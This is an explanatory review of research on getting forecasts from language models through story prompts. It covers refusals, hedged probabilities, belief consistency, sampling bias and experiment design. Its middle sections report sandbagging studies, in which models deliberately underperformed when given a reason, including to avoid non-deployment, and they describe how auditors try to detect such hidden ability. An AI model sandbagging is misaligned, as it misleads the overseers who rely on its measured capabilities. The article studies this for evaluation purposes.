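The same calculation for the other acting awards gives some wide ranges, because Pham and Cunningham did not report every kind of answer separately.

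| Award | Model | Direct answers naming one winner | Share of those that were right | Share of all stories that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | GPT-4 | 26 | 73% | 97% |
| Actor | GPT-3.5 | 17 | 100% | 80% |
| Actress | GPT-4 | about 59 | 22% | 42% |
| Supporting Actress | GPT-4 | 35 to 57 | 61% to 100% | 99% |
| Supporting Actress | GPT-3.5 | 34 to 61 | 56% to 100% | 73% |
| Supporting Actor | GPT-4 | 32 or 66 | 78% or 38% | 100% |

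GPT-3.5's results for Best Actor are the clearest case of a story overcoming reluctance to name a winner without improving the forecast. When asked directly, the model chose Smith every time it named only one person. The stories raised the number of answers choosing him from 17 to 80 only because more of them named a single winner, and some of the extra picks were wrong. Most of the reluctance was hedging, since 55 of the direct answers listed several names and 28 were refusals.

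For Best Actress, GPT-3.5 named Stewart in 68 direct answers and Colman in 69 stories. Even if all 32 other direct answers had become wins for Colman, she would have had only 32. The story must have changed GPT-3.5's choice from one losing nominee to another.

The formula reveals nothing about the economic forecasts, because both models refused every direct request.

By May 2024, GPT-3.5 named Smith every time it was asked directly about Best Actor. Its refusals had disappeared, and so had the story's 63-point advantage. This fits the refusal explanation, but OpenAI had also updated the model's training data, and a story can't improve on direct answers that already score 100%.

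### The missing forced-choice prompt

Pham and Cunningham's two prompts differed both in whether they asked for fiction and in whether they required a single name. Separating these changes takes four prompts:

| | Free to name nobody | Must name one person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Who is most likely to win?" | "Who will win? Reply with one name only." |
| Story | "Write a scene in which a family discusses who might win." | "Write a scene in which the presenter announces the winner." |

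Pham and Cunningham tested only versions of the top-left and bottom-right prompts, so they lacked the control in the top right, the forced-choice question. If the model had named Smith about 97% of the time there, fiction would have added nothing to his rate, whereas a rate of 73% would have meant that fiction added about 24 points. Testing the free story would show whether fiction makes a model commit to a name even when the plot doesn't require it.

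Later experiments suggest that a forced-choice question would have worked. Dai, Teehan and Ren (*Are LLMs Prescient?*, 2024) tested eight models on 31,510 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which a program had written from news articles. They told the models to give definite answers and not to say they couldn't predict the future. Later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly ever refused.

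Schoenegger and colleagues also got direct answers to almost all their questions by asking for a percentage in a fixed format. Across 38 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. More than a third of the refusals came from one prompt that told the models not to forecast if they thought they couldn't. Without it, the overall rate was about 1.8%. Fiction therefore isn't necessary to get an answer, though GPT-4 may have refused at a different rate in 2023, since these models were newer and the questions were different.

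A prompt that forces an answer can also make things worse by replacing a refusal with a confident mistake, such as GPT-3.5's predictions that J. K. Simmons would win. Pham and Cunningham's scoring treats a refusal and a wrong name as equally bad, but someone betting on the Oscars would much rather get the refusal.

### Where refusals come from

Language models refuse questions partly because of the training that turns them into assistants. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) compared versions of Llama 2 before and after this training, using questions that no model could answer, so refusing was the right response. The two versions without this training refused about 7% of the questions, while the corresponding chat versions refused 25% and 30%. A model that has learned not to invent facts may also refuse a question about next year's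 Oscars, even if its developer has no rule against predictions.

Dai and colleagues' results support this explanation. The model Mixtral-8x7B refused 14% to 28% of true-or-false questions when it relied only on its training, 3% to 15% when it was given recent news articles, and at most 4.2% when it was given the article that contained the answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals partly reflect a lack of useful knowledge.

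If so, getting a model to answer won't always produce a good forecast. Mixtral was right on 36% of the true-or-false questions about 2024, worse than tossing a coin, because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If it refused 28% of those questions, the highest rate they report, it was right on 0.36 / 0.72, or 50%, of the ones it answered. A story that stopped it refusing could therefore have raised its score to 50% without revealing any skill.

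Some refusals seem to depend on the subject, as Pham and Cunningham suspected. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models about the 2024 US presidential election and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused questions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. The study attributes such refusals to safeguards against election misinformation, but this is a conjecture. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), two of twelve models declined some forecasting questions, presumably because of their content policies. A comparison that leaves out refusals can be misleading if one model answers only the easy questions, so researchers should report both the refusal rate and the accuracy of the answers.

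### Cautious probabilities

A model can also answer every question and still be too cautious. The forecasting system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* beat the human crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure, with estimates between 30% and 70%. The system's Brier score was 0.199 and the crowd's was 0.246 (lower is better). But the crowd did better on questions where it was highly confident, because the system kept hedging even as the evidence became decisive. The researchers suspect that safety training caused the hedging.

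Removing such caution improves the Brier score only if the event is close to certain. If a model gives a probability of 80% and a researcher reads its story as a forecast of 100%, the story has the better expected score only when the true probability is above 90%.

Experiments with other prompts show that bolder forecasts aren't always better. With Schoenegger and colleagues' control prompt, forecasts were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%. Their Bayesian prompt increased that distance to 20 points but made forecasts significantly worse. Asking models to reason step by step increased it to 17 points and improved accuracy slightly, if at all. Stories also don't reliably make models less cautious, since both Claude Sonnet models became more hesitant in Lu's scripts.

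### Underperforming on purpose

Language models can sandbag when someone gives them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it got right under other instructions. In another experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. The researchers supplied the reason in both cases, so the results don't show how often models sandbag in ordinary use.

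A model can sandbag without scoring suspiciously low. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot test in which small models were told to sandbag. None scored significantly below chance in any of 12 conditions. Llama-3-8B chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time instead of avoiding the right answers.

To study whether hidden ability can be recovered, researchers need models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They tried to restore the models' full performance without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good example often recovered most of that performance. Multiple-choice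 questions took a few hundred examples, and training on poor examples recovered less.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, a story prompt reveals forecasting ability only if the better answer comes from the model's knowledge of the contest. If the model named Kotsur as the winner because his name came first or because his victory made a moving ending, the prompt supplied the answer.

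Better performance after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and another team tried to tell them apart. Using mainly transcripts and different prompts, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, improved the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones. One sandbagging model gained less from new prompts than some honest models did.

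Further training worked better. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the investigators ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. But one honest model also gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. On a computer security test, a sandbagging model gained about 35 points from an example, although it had been underperforming by only about 13. The size of an improvement therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much a model was sandbagging.

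Taylor and colleagues also trained the models not to refuse, but this did not restore any of the hidden performance. If a story works by getting past a refusal, there is little reason to expect it to undo sandbagging. However, the researchers had trained their models to sandbag, and a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to might respond differently.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes an explanation of how sandbagging works inside such models. The explanation could help auditors bring out hidden ability, but the paper warns that someone could also use it to make sandbagging harder to undo.

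### Sandbagging on forecasts

No published study appears to have tested whether language models sandbag on forecasting questions, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to think they do. When they gave a single name for Best Actor, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named their favourite more often than anyone else, which a model hiding its favourite would not have done. GPT-4's preference for Stewart in its direct answers was a sensible forecast that turned out wrong, although the stories' better results make it look more like sandbagging. Stewart was also the favourite among awards forecasters in late 2021.

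Lu's results count against the idea that stories reveal a large hidden ability. The models answered nearly all the direct questions, and most of them did worse in scripts, as would be expected if stories help mainly by getting answers from models that would otherwise refuse. The results don't rule out sandbagging, since a model could also underperform in a script. Lu's rule that the experts are never wrong may also have hidden a small benefit.

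Schoenegger and colleagues also tried to encourage more effort by offering models a tip, explaining how the forecasts would be scored, or saying that the answer was extremely important. If the models had been holding back effort that such encouragement could draw out, their forecasts should have improved. All three prompts made the Brier score slightly worse, by 0.004 to 0.006, but none of the changes was significant.

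Sandbagging would be harder to detect in forecasts than in mathematics, because even an excellent forecaster is often wrong about individual events. Researchers would have to compare average scores over many questions. Even with 334 questions, the standard error for o3's direct forecasts in Lu's main set was about 0.01, so a model could make its forecasts slightly worse without anyone noticing.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets harmless data-analysis questions and a warning that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Researchers could adapt this to forecasting by giving a model the same unresolved questions with and without such a warning. If the warning made the Brier score worse, they could repeat both conditions with a story prompt and see whether the gap closed. They would also need a forced-choice question in each condition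 to avoid mistaking a refusal for a deliberately bad forecast.

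## What a narrated future reveals about a model's beliefs

Suppose a model gives a software project a 30% chance of being late when asked directly, but describes a delay in 80 of the 100 December reports it writes. It answered the direct question and shows no sign of sandbagging. A manager might still conclude that the model "really" expects a delay and that the stories revealed this. Whether the manager is right depends on what it means for a language model to have a belief and on what the endings of its stories measure.

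### What would count as a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs. One practical approach is to check whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its other answers. A model that believes the project has a 30% chance of being late should rate it as less likely to be late than a project to which it gives a 50% chance. The model should also turn down a bet that wins $2 if the project is late and loses $1 if it isn't, because the bet makes money on average only if the chance of delay is above one third. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, checks whether their answers stay consistent across related questions. It reports that larger models are consistent more often.

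Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked 16 questions about every case. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

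Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate.

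A stated probability was a good measure of this hidden number. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. Many needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even if the payoffs were the same as in another version of the question.

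A model's decisions may also reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose an engineer gives two projects the same 30% chance of delay but books a launch party for only one, and the other finishes late. If this keeps happening, the bookings reflect knowledge that the engineer's probabilities omit. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained extra information about who was ill, but only a little for the strongest models.

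Neither experiment included a story set in the future. But they do show that a capable model's stated probability already predicts much of what the model does, so anyone who prefers its stories to that probability needs a reason. The stated probability may still be inaccurate, since a model can be consistent about a project's chances and wrong about them.

### Three readings of a forecast

Besides the stated probability and the sampled frequency, researchers can use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the question is "Will the project be late?" and the model assigns 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities,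 which not every developer provides.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared stated and token probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | One stated probability | Average of ten stated probabilities | "Yes" and "No" tokens |
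|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

Token probabilities did worse than the other method for every model, and Llama's were worse than answering 50% every time. Yet given one event that happened and one that didn't, Llama assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 66% of the time by either method. Its token probabilities therefore contained similar information but were much too extreme.

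Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. If a model reasons that a delay is 60% likely, the natural next word is "Yes", and the model may give that word a probability of 99%. The 99% measures how clearly the answer follows from the reasoning, not how likely the delay is.

Averaging ten stated probabilities improved the scores, but this isn't the same as counting outcomes in stories, which may all have the likelier ending.

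Other comparisons are less favourable to stated probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that a model's stated confidence is less reliable than its token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. But as Dai and colleagues point out, most research on models' confidence concerns questions with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems. Forecasting is different because even a perfect forecaster is often unsure of the answer.

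*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found neither method clearly better on 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. Both matched human forecasts poorly. However, the study tested small models and averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which partly measures how predictable the answer's wording is.

The two methods can also work together. When a model is about to write a percentage, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to "60", 0.3 to "70" and 0.2 to "40", which gives a weighted average of 59%. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) used such averages and got a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But they also gave their system recent news and corrected its calibration, so the averaging may have contributed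 little.

In published work, all three readings appear to have been compared only on opinion surveys, not on forecasting questions with stories as the samples. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models predicted how people would answer. In that work, asking a model to state the whole distribution of answers worked better than using its token probabilities or having it write a series of sample answers.

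### What a story samples

Even a model that predicted text perfectly wouldn't narrate outcomes in proportion to how often they happen. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explain why by comparing a model's training data to footage from a camera. If a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, a program trained to predict the footage can be correct even though the diamond is gone. A language model's "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet, so the model learns what people write, which is related to what happens but isn't the same.

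A prompt gives the model the beginning of a text, and the model estimates how a text with that beginning would continue. If the prompt is the headline and date of an article about a project, the share of continuations in which the company cancels the project estimates

P(article reports a cancellation | someone wrote the article),

and not P(cancellation). These differ whenever people are more likely to write about one outcome than another.

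Suppose companies cancel 10% of their projects, and a trade magazine covers half of the cancelled projects and a tenth of the completed ones. Out of 1,000 projects, companies cancel 100 and complete 900, so the magazine publishes 50 articles about cancellations and 90 about completions. Cancellations therefore appear in 50 of 140 articles, or about 36%. A model that had learned to imitate the magazine perfectly would also write about a cancellation in about 36% of its articles, although the true chance is 10%.

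In general, the odds of an event in the articles equal its real odds multiplied by how much more likely people are to write about it when it happens than when it doesn't. Here that is (0.1 / 0.9) × 5, or about 0.56, a probability of about 36%. A forecast of 36% would have an expected Brier score of 0.156, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

This problem is small when people write the same kind of text whatever happens. Newspapers report the Oscar winners every year and the inflation rate every month, so the existence of a report reveals almost nothing about its contents. The problem is much larger for wars, bankruptcies and epidemics, because newspapers report that a bank has failed but rarely that one is still open. This is another reason why success at predicting the Oscars is a poor guide to how well stories predict rare disasters.

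Every future-dated article in a model's training data was written by someone who didn't know what would happen, perhaps as science fiction, a joke or a company's sales pitch. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that models of the time wrote what someone in the present would write while pretending to be in the future, rather than predicting real future articles. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to use "today" to mean the time of writing instead of the future date in the prompt.

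Hubinger and colleagues also asked an early version of GPT-3.5 whether extracts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it was erratic, and might reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had once included an example in which a future date seemed to improve a model's answer, but removed it when further tests suggested the effect might not be real.

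Developers could reduce the problem by training models on text in date order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has seen. They could also label every training text with its date and web address. A researcher could then ask the model for a page from a reliable newspaper's website on a future date, which the model would be less likely to confuse with a short story. Neither method would remove the magazine's bias toward cancelled projects.

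### Text written by other AI systems

A real article from the future may also have been written by an AI system. When Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an essay called "The future of AI", the essay ended with the statement that "an AI writer" had written it. They argue that models will infer AI authorship more often as AI systems write more of the internet and get better at writing. In 1990, for instance, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two human players, whereas today it probably came from computers.

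A story used for an ordinary forecast may therefore reproduce the habits of AI-written news. If AI writers tend to describe every product launch as a success, a model that accurately predicts their articles will do the same. Asking for more stories won't help, because the model imitates the same kind of author in each one.

Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about requests for text that people would be unlikely to write, such as a complete solution to AI safety published within a year. A model might infer that the most likely author is a very capable and deceptive AI. The model would then write misleading text, even though it is not trying to deceive anyone itself and may be much less capable than the AI it imitates. The researchers recommend prompts that make human authors more likely, though they consider this a hard problem.

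### Genre and narrator

Genre can change how often an outcome appears in text even more than the choice of which events to write about. Suppose 1% of elections are followed by a coup. If news reports are five times as likely to cover an election's aftermath when there is a coup, about 5% of those reports will include one. If thrillers are 50 times as likely to depict an election's aftermath when there is a coup, about 34% of those thrillers will include one. A model that had learned both genres would write about coups at very different rates depending on the genre, with no change in what it had learned about coups.

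The choice of narrator can have a similar effect. Companies are more likely to call in an auditor when a project has gone wrong, so the prompt "Write the auditor's report on the project" suggests trouble. Asking for a speech at a launch party suggests that the launch happened. Pham and Cunningham's scenes with Powell and the economist may have differed partly for this reason. Lu's script had narrators who were never wrong, which is more common in fiction than in life.

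A model can also draw conclusions from any small detail in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knew little about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while one that knew he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. Similarly, asking for a speech about "an extraordinary year" probably makes a recession more likely in the story.

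### The cost of choosing one ending

Selection and genre usually make dramatic outcomes appear too often. Language models trained as assistants also tend to give the same answer repeatedly, which is nearly the opposite problem.

Suppose the true chance of a delay is 60%, and the model describes a delay in 97% of its reports. Someone who uses 97% as the forecast has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.97)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.97)² ≈ 0.38,

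compared with 0.24 for saying 60%. The stories have picked the likelier outcome and still produced a worse forecast than answering 50% without any knowledge of the project.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed how strong this tendency can be. They asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It chose A in all 200 trials. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. It answered 42 in 78% of trials when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of trials when told not to pick 42.

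Raising the temperature, a setting that usually makes a model's answers more varied, can't solve the problem. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second, a gap of 14 in natural logarithms. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so the split would require a temperature of about 14 / 0.85, or nearly 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

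In these tasks the prompt specified the probabilities, whereas a forecaster has to work them out. Jang and colleagues' test on opinion surveys is closer to forecasting. They had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people of various ages, incomes and political views. When they asked the same imagined person a question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. They also measured how far the combined answers were from the real survey results, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.46 for the imagined people and 0.22 when GPT-4o described how the public would answer.

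Models sometimes choose the most likely outcome too rarely. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave heads a probability of 68% when asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The best change to its prompt or settings reduced the average error across the paper's tests by only 19%. Further training aimed at this problem lowered the probability of heads to 4%. Larger models without that training did no better than the small one.

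### How assistant training narrows the stories

Much of this repetition comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from each stage. They measured how far its answers were from five target distributions, using the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
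|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.24 |
| After training on sample responses | 0.32 |
| After training on preferred responses | 0.41 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Longer training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on far more code was slightly better at this than the original (0.17 compared with 0.20), while the assistant version did much worse (0.54). But models without assistant training weren't reliable either, and each one tested failed at least two of the five tasks.

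A researcher who wants a wider range of stories could therefore use a model that has had no assistant training. Its stories would probably be closer to the range of texts people write. Hubinger and colleagues mainly describe models of this kind and are unsure how well their account fits assistants. Despite the title of Pham and Cunningham's article, the ChatGPT models they used were assistants, so their 100 scenes probably varied less than 100 scenes by the underlying model would have.

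The two distortions can't simply be corrected with a formula, because they often have opposite effects. An event with a 10% chance might appear in 36% of the articles that a pure text predictor writes, but an assistant that always chooses the most likely ending would never include it. Even if an assistant included the event in 10% of its stories, the match with the event's actual probability could be a coincidence.

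### When a model settles on an ending

A researcher learns more from a large number of stories if each one reaches its ending separately. If the model picks a winner before writing the first word, 100 scenes of a family watching the Oscars mostly repeat the same choice. If it picks the winner along the way, the ending could depend on an early detail, such as which actor the daughter admires.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied how far ahead models represent what happens in a story. They had four open models write 500 stories each, prompted only with "Write a long story". Another model, GPT-6 Sol, divided the stories into 23,355 events, about 12 per story, and labelled each event according to whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have several labels.

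The researchers then recorded each model's internal activity at the end of every event and trained a simple statistical program, called a probe, to predict the labels of later events from that activity. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Guessing from label frequency alone would have scored between 0.43 and 0.47. In all four models, the probes still beat that baseline at least four events ahead.

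However, some of this information was available to anyone reading the story so far. If two characters have just had a bitter argument, their relationship is likely to change soon. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar programs on the text alone. The probes were clearly better than these programs at predicting the next event, but not any later one. This suggests that the models contained general information about what kinds of events would happen, and more specific information only about the next one. The results give no evidence that the models had worked out a complete plot in advance.

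Jung and colleagues predicted types of event, such as a change in a relationship, rather than particular outcomes, such as who wins an award. Their prompts also left the plot completely open, whereas a prompt that lists five nominees might lead a model to choose the winner immediately. Still, the results make it plausible that the first half of a story influences the forecast in the second half.

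Smolin and Wilder found something similar in models' reasoning. They had two models reason about the same case several times without giving a probability, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's belief about a case therefore depends partly on what it has just written. This supports averaging many separate attempts, and it makes any single story a poor guide to what the model would usually predict.

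A researcher could test a story in the same way, by cutting it off just before the winner's name and having the model finish it 20 times. If the same actor wins every time, but different actors win when the model writes the whole story afresh, the text before the name has settled the result. The researcher could then read that text to see whether it gives reasons for the actor to win or only an incidental detail, such as a daughter who likes that actor.

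### How to use stories when asking for a forecast

To rule out leakage, researchers should compare prompts on questions that haven't resolved yet, record each forecast with its date, and score it when the outcome is known. For each question, they should compare a direct request for a probability, a forced-choice question, and several kinds of story, such as a news report, an internal memo, and a conversation set on the day before the event, when nobody knows the result.

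The researcher should run the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation. If the true frequency is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 stories and 5 points with 100. More stories make the estimated frequency more precise but don't remove the effects of genre or repetition. Varying the prompt helps more. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and reworded the survey questions, the distance from the real results fell by 21%. Asking the model to give a probability for each possible outcome worked even better.

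While waiting for the results, the researcher can check whether the forecasts are coherent. The probabilities of "late" and "not late" should add up to 100%, and "more than three months late" shouldn't be rated more likely than "late". Soru and Marshall made sure that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different candidates winning an election, never totalled more than 100%.

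Counts from a single story prompt automatically pass that last check, since each story has only one winner. Comparing different prompts is a better test. If the company has announced a merger in 40% of the stories set in June, it should have done so in at least 40% of the stories set in December. If the December figure is 25%, at least one of the two prompts is distorting the forecast.

However, coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that such checks work on unresolved questions but that a model can game them. For example, a model that answers 50% to both "Will the project be late?" and "Will it be on time?" passes the first check even if it has no information about the project.

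When the stories and the stated probability disagree, averaging them hides the reason. For the model that gives a 30% probability of a delay but describes one in 80 reports out of 100, the researcher could first replace the report with a dull monthly status update. If the frequency falls to 30%, the style of the original report probably caused the extra delays. If it stays at 80%, the researcher should read the reports to see what causes the delays. Perhaps in most of them the supplier's contract runs out in October. The researcher can check whether this is true and, if it is, ask directly for the probability of a delay with the contract date in the prompt. If the stated probability then rises to 50%, the stories included a relevant fact that may have been missing from the first estimate. If the contract is invented, it is no reason to change the forecast, however convincing the stories are.

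With enough resolved questions, the researcher could also use Yamin and colleagues' test to find out whether stories contain information that stated probabilities omit. The researcher would take all the projects to which the model gave about a 30% chance of delay and group them by how often its stories described a delay. If 45% of the projects with many stories of delay finished late, but only 15% of those with few did, the stories would have added useful information. If both groups finished late 30% of the time, the researcher could stop asking for stories and use the stated probability.
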